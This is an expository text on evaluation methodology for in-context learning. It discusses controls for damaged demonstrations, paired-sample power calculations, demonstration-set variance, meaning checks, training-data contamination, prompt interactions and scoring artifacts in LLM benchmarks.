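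Unfamiliar tasks provide better evidence that current models can use demonstrations, because knowledge from training helps less. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the names of fruits stand for points on a graph that the model must work out from the prompt, and the model is asked which fruit lies two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, even though the researchers turned off its reasoning and allowed only a one-word answer. Accuracy was clearly lower when they shuffled the sequence of fruits that reveals the graph, so the model was not just eliminating unlikely answers.

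## What an accuracy drop can and cannot show

If a model scores 80% both with clean demonstrations and after a researcher damages them, it may have ignored the demonstrations, or it may have used them but relied on its prior where they were wrong. A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because the damage may have removed information, distracted the model or made the prompt look unusual. Further test conditions can often separate these explanations if the differences in accuracy are larger than chance would produce.

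### Rival explanations and their controls

| Result | Possible explanation | Control | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | The model ignores the demonstrations | Flipped labels | Accuracy falls |
| No drop | The prior makes up for the damage | "Foo" and "bar" as labels, with the same share wrong | Accuracy still holds up |
| No drop | The model cannot do the task anyway | Clean and zero-shot prompts, compared with guessing | Clean accuracy is well above guessing |
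| No drop | Gains on some questions offset losses on others | Item-by-item comparison | Few answers change |
| Drop | The model uses the input-label mapping | Flipped labels, in a two-class task | They do no more harm than random labels |
| Drop | Extra text distracts the model | Unrelated text of equal length, added to clean demonstrations | Accuracy falls much less |
| Drop | The prompt looks unfamiliar | Equally odd formatting, with the content intact | Accuracy stays the same |
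| Drop | The scoring program misreads the answers | A second scoring method, applied to the same answers | The drop is just as large |

One control is rarely enough. If flipped labels leave accuracy unchanged too, the model may still be using the labels a little, which researchers can detect in its probabilities. For typos and synonyms, researchers also need the two-by-two design, in which they alter the demonstrations and the question separately. A measure must also be able to give more than one result, unlike the override rate in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which is zero by definition.

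The "foo" and "bar" control needs partial noise, because when half of the labels in a two-class prompt are wrong, any model has to guess. When only 20% are wrong, a model can still learn the rule from the rest. If accuracy then stays high, the model did not need its prior to correct the errors.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) shows why instruction length needs its own control. On hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step prompts and 52.5% when it had to answer in JSON. With equally detailed instructions in plain prose, it scored 80.7%. Longer instructions therefore account for about 8 of the 36 points lost, and the JSON format accounts for the other 28.

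### Counting the answers that change

Let b be the share of questions that a model gets right with clean demonstrations but wrong with damaged ones, and let c be the share for which the reverse is true. The drop in accuracy is b − c, and the share of questions where correctness changes is b + c. When Cheng, Pan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B's errors with and without demonstrations, the corresponding b − c was almost zero, but b + c was not.

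Some answers would change even if the prompt did not, because many systems choose words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this in *JudgeSense* by giving models that grade text the same instruction twice, as well as a reworded one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a summary the same coherence rating in 61.6% of cases when the instruction was reworded and 67.0% when it was identical, so most of the disagreement was random variation. Running the clean prompt twice would give experiments on demonstrations the same baseline.

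Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use such changes to estimate the share of variance due to the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly in a share p of its altered versions, that question contributes p(1 − p) to the variance due to the prompt. The rest of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each version only once, so these shares include random variation and are upper limits.

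### How many questions a test needs

In the 2022 experiment, random labels lowered classification scores by an average of 2.6 points. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall of that size, from 80% to 77.4%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it exists (80% power). If each condition uses its own random sample of questions, the number needed per condition is

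N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.774 × 0.226) / 0.026² ≈ 3,900.

Using the same questions in both conditions reduces this number. A hard question tends to be hard with either prompt, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance of the difference as

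p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results. Putting this in place of the bracket above gives the following numbers for the same fall of 2.6 points.

| Correlation ρ | Right, then wrong (b) | Wrong, then right (c) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% | 15.5% | 3,889 |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 7.1% | 1,946 |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 781 |

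The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the questions where correctness changes. With 1,000 questions, the last row corresponds to about 47 losses and 21 gains. The test statistic is (47 − 21)/√(47 + 21) ≈ 3.2, well above the threshold of 1.96. In the first row, 181 losses and 155 gains give only 1.4, although accuracy falls by the same amount. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) treats the agreement rate, the size of the test set and the expected difference as the three things that determine power.

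In Kotawala's comparison of 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. The saving should be larger when one model answers with two prompts, since its answers probably agree more often than those of two different models. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying the sample size for unpaired data by (1 − ρ). With three of five standard formulas and software tools, this gives only half the sample size a paired test needs.

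Small tests can miss large effects. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5, a test has 80% power only if accuracy falls from 80% by at least about 12 points. Finding no significant drop on 100 questions is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 36 of their 87 usable results were smaller than the test could reliably detect, and they classify them as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect.

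### Different demonstrations and different orders

More test questions do not help if every question follows the same 16 demonstrations. Those 16 may happen to be unusually helpful, or one wrong label may happen to land next to the question. Ignoring some finer terms, the variance of the estimated drop is

σ²/N + τ²/S,

where σ² is the variance between questions, N the number of questions, τ the standard deviation of the drop across sets of demonstrations, and S the number of sets.

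Suppose τ is 5 points. With one demonstration set, the standard error is at least 5 points, however large N is. With five sets, it is at least 2.2 points. Detecting a fall of 2.6 points with 80% power would take about (2.8 × 5/2.6)² ≈ 29 sets, even with unlimited questions. Min and colleagues averaged over many datasets, and therefore over more sets, but this doesn't make the result for any single dataset reliable.

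Researchers control these random choices with seeds, numbers that determine what a program draws. Different seeds should change the choice of demonstrations, their order and any random labels. Within each draw, the clean and damaged prompts should use the same demonstrations in the same order, so that an unusually good set helps both. Drawing new demonstrations for every question, as Wei and colleagues did, keeps the results from depending on a few sets.

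Sampling several answers to each question reduces the effect of randomness in a model's output, but it does not make up for having few questions or few sets of demonstrations. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) allows for this repeated sampling.

### Comparing amounts of noise

A 10% chance of a typo in each word changes many more demonstrations than a 10% rate of wrong labels. If each demonstration is a 20-word review, about 88% of them, or 14 of 16, will contain at least one typo. With 10% of the labels wrong, only one or two of the 16 change.

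The changes also differ in what they destroy. In a balanced two-class task, a correct label carries one bit of information about the class. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, this falls to

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits,

so almost half of the information in each label is gone. A reader who sees "actign" loses almost nothing.

*Brittlebench* shows why alterations are hard to rank. In zero-shot tests on six benchmarks, the most harmful change to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and the most harmful padding lowered it by 1.9. The default setting for typos gives each word a 50% chance of an error, while padding adds five characters at each end of the prompt. A test with a typo in every fiftieth word and hundreds of added quotation marks might well reverse the order.

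Plotting accuracy against the amount of each alteration is more informative than reporting a single drop. Romanou and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, but it fluctuated as extra spaces and line breaks increased. Quotation-mark alterations reduced accuracy more when there were more of them. The curves show how each alteration affects accuracy, but their horizontal axes use different units.

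Ranking types of noise requires a common scale, and the right one depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for customer messages would want to test each type of noise at the rate it occurs in those messages. A researcher studying tokens might change the same number of tokens each time, as Zheng and Saparov tried to do. Another option is to match alterations by how often they make human readers answer wrongly. These scales could give different rankings, so claims such as "synonyms are worse than typos" mean little without a stated scale.

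### Checking that the meaning survives

If replacing a word with a synonym changes the right answer, the recorded label becomes wrong, and the researcher's mistake counts as the model's error. Bellibatlu and colleagues had to correct a similar error. One instruction in an earlier, withdrawn version of their benchmark reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which made every model look less consistent than it was.

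Romanou and colleagues accept an altered question if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains what a reader needs to find it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted function words, merged words or split words, and found that five failed this test. The failures involved small but crucial words, as when an edit broke up "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs in 94% of cases.

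When test questions are altered, bad edits can lower accuracy by no more than the failure rate. If 0.2% of the edits make the recorded answer wrong, they can explain a drop of at most 0.2 percentage points. Tran's small test suggested a failure rate of 26% for changes to words, which could account for most drops in the literature. This limit doesn't apply to edited demonstrations, because one misleading demonstration can affect every question that follows it.

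To check whether a demonstration's label still fits after a word is replaced with a synonym, researchers can remove the label and ask people who have not seen the original to supply one. If they give the gold label, it still fits. Someone should also compare the two versions, since a replacement can make the text strange or false while the label stays correct. For example, using "sidereal day" in the duck-egg problem changes the problem without changing its answer.

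Researchers should not decide whether to discard an edit based on how the tested models respond to it, because they could then throw out exactly the edits that cause errors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) avoids this problem by dropping a paraphrase if either of two judges rejected it, without using the tested models' answers to choose. The judges must also work from the text itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues disregarded the unanimous agreement in their own automated check because the checkers had consulted the program that generated the instructions.

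### Test questions that were in the training data

A model's training text may include the test questions and their answers. The model can then give a memorised answer however damaged the demonstrations are, so it looks more robust than it is. If a model has memorised 40% of the questions, and damaged demonstrations lower its accuracy on the others by 10 points, the overall drop is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Memorisation also raises the zero-shot score, which makes clean demonstrations look less useful.

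Memorising test answers differs from having an ordinary prior. A model that has learned what praise looks like will apply that knowledge to film reviews it has never encountered. A memorised answer doesn't show how the model would handle new reviews. The zero-shot score combines both effects, so we cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

A better check is to repeat the experiment on questions written after the model's training ended, or on private texts such as the Slack messages that Kossen and colleagues used. If random labels lower accuracy by 6 points on the old questions and 10 on new ones of similar difficulty, memorisation is a plausible cause of the smaller drop. Using unrelated labels such as "foo" only partly solves the problem, because a model that has memorised which reviews are positive can use that to infer what "foo" means.

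Typos in the test question may also prevent the model from recalling an answer it has memorised, in which case the drop in accuracy overstates how badly the model reads typos. Altering only the demonstrations avoids this problem, since the question keeps its original wording.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the prompt

Suppose random labels lower accuracy from 80% to 78% with a detailed instruction, and from 70% to 55% with a bare one. The drops are 2 and 15 points, so their average of 8.5 points describes neither prompt. Statisticians call the 13-point difference between the two drops an interaction.

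Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, looked for interactions among ten design choices by testing all 1,536 combinations. They used LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning, on 600 questions from ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset. The choices included the wording of the instruction, the balance of labels and the number of demonstrations (two or five), but not whether the labels were wrong.

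Large models scored from below chance to 67%, depending on the combination of choices. The wording of the instruction for the test question had the largest average effect and changed the effects of many other choices. Calibration, which corrects for a model's preference for certain labels, had eight significant interactions. On average, it lowered accuracy for all models except the smallest, which got its best results from calibration with certain instructions. These interactions may be why calibration generally helped in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* but not in these tests.

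The evidence that the choices interact is stronger than the evidence for their ranking. Weber and colleagues compared the two best of 15 instructions with the two worst, so a large effect was almost guaranteed. Going from two to five demonstrations is a milder change, so comparing the sizes of the two effects doesn't reliably show which choice matters more.

Weber and colleagues also found few or no interactions for the number of demonstrations and the balance of labels, and conclude that researchers can take those small effects at face value. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because they counted only interactions with a p-value below 0.00059, to allow for the many tests, and could have missed moderate ones. They also acknowledge that the smaller models did poorly on ANLI, so no choice could have made much difference there.

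Even two instructions with similar accuracy often led to different answers. An experiment on damaged demonstrations should therefore compare clean and damaged prompts under several instructions, which requires more testing. If the results for two instructions are independent, detecting a given difference between their accuracy drops takes about twice as many questions as detecting a single drop of that size.

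### Drops that come from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

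On ARC-Challenge's science questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy across templates was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points with the judge. On MATH's competition problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, and both methods gave stable results.

However, the ARC-Challenge comparison changed more than the scoring. The model wrote out an answer for the judge, whereas the conventional method only read its probabilities for the options. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) distinguish between rescoring stored answers and generating new ones, and only rescoring isolates the scoring method. In their audit of cybersecurity tests, switching between option probabilities and written answers affected eight of ten models. The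 largest effect was 40.9 points, but the median was 2.8.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates, which they take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. However, correctness changed at least once on the other 27%, and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Their study gives good evidence that average accuracy is stable, but weaker evidence that individual answers are.

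In response to this work, *JudgeSense* tests whether the judges are sensitive to wording. With ordinary noise subtracted, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18 points for coherence ratings, 6 for factual accuracy and 3 for relevance. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same company, the effects for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the study's 2-point threshold.

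These results do not overturn the earlier argument. Hua and colleagues gave the judge essentially the same instruction for all 12 templates, so poor wording in that instruction should not create large differences between templates. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which makes its task easier. A different judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

*Brittlebench* also scores written answers, and its results partly agree. Paraphrasing the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points on average, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Changing individual words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively. Better scoring can remove much of the apparent sensitivity to templates, but damaged text still causes real errors.

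Altering the demonstrations can change the form of a model's answers as well as their correctness. Researchers should therefore keep the raw answers, report how many the scoring program could not read in each condition, and rescore them with a second method. Any leniency in scoring has to apply equally to right and wrong answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that allowing paraphrases of only the correct option inflated scores by 5 to 9 points.

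Lenient scoring can also hide an effect. If the demonstrations use "foo" for favourable reviews and the model writes "positive", a judge might accept the answer because it identifies the right class. That is reasonable when testing whether the model can tell the classes apart, but not when testing whether it adopts the labels in its demonstrations.
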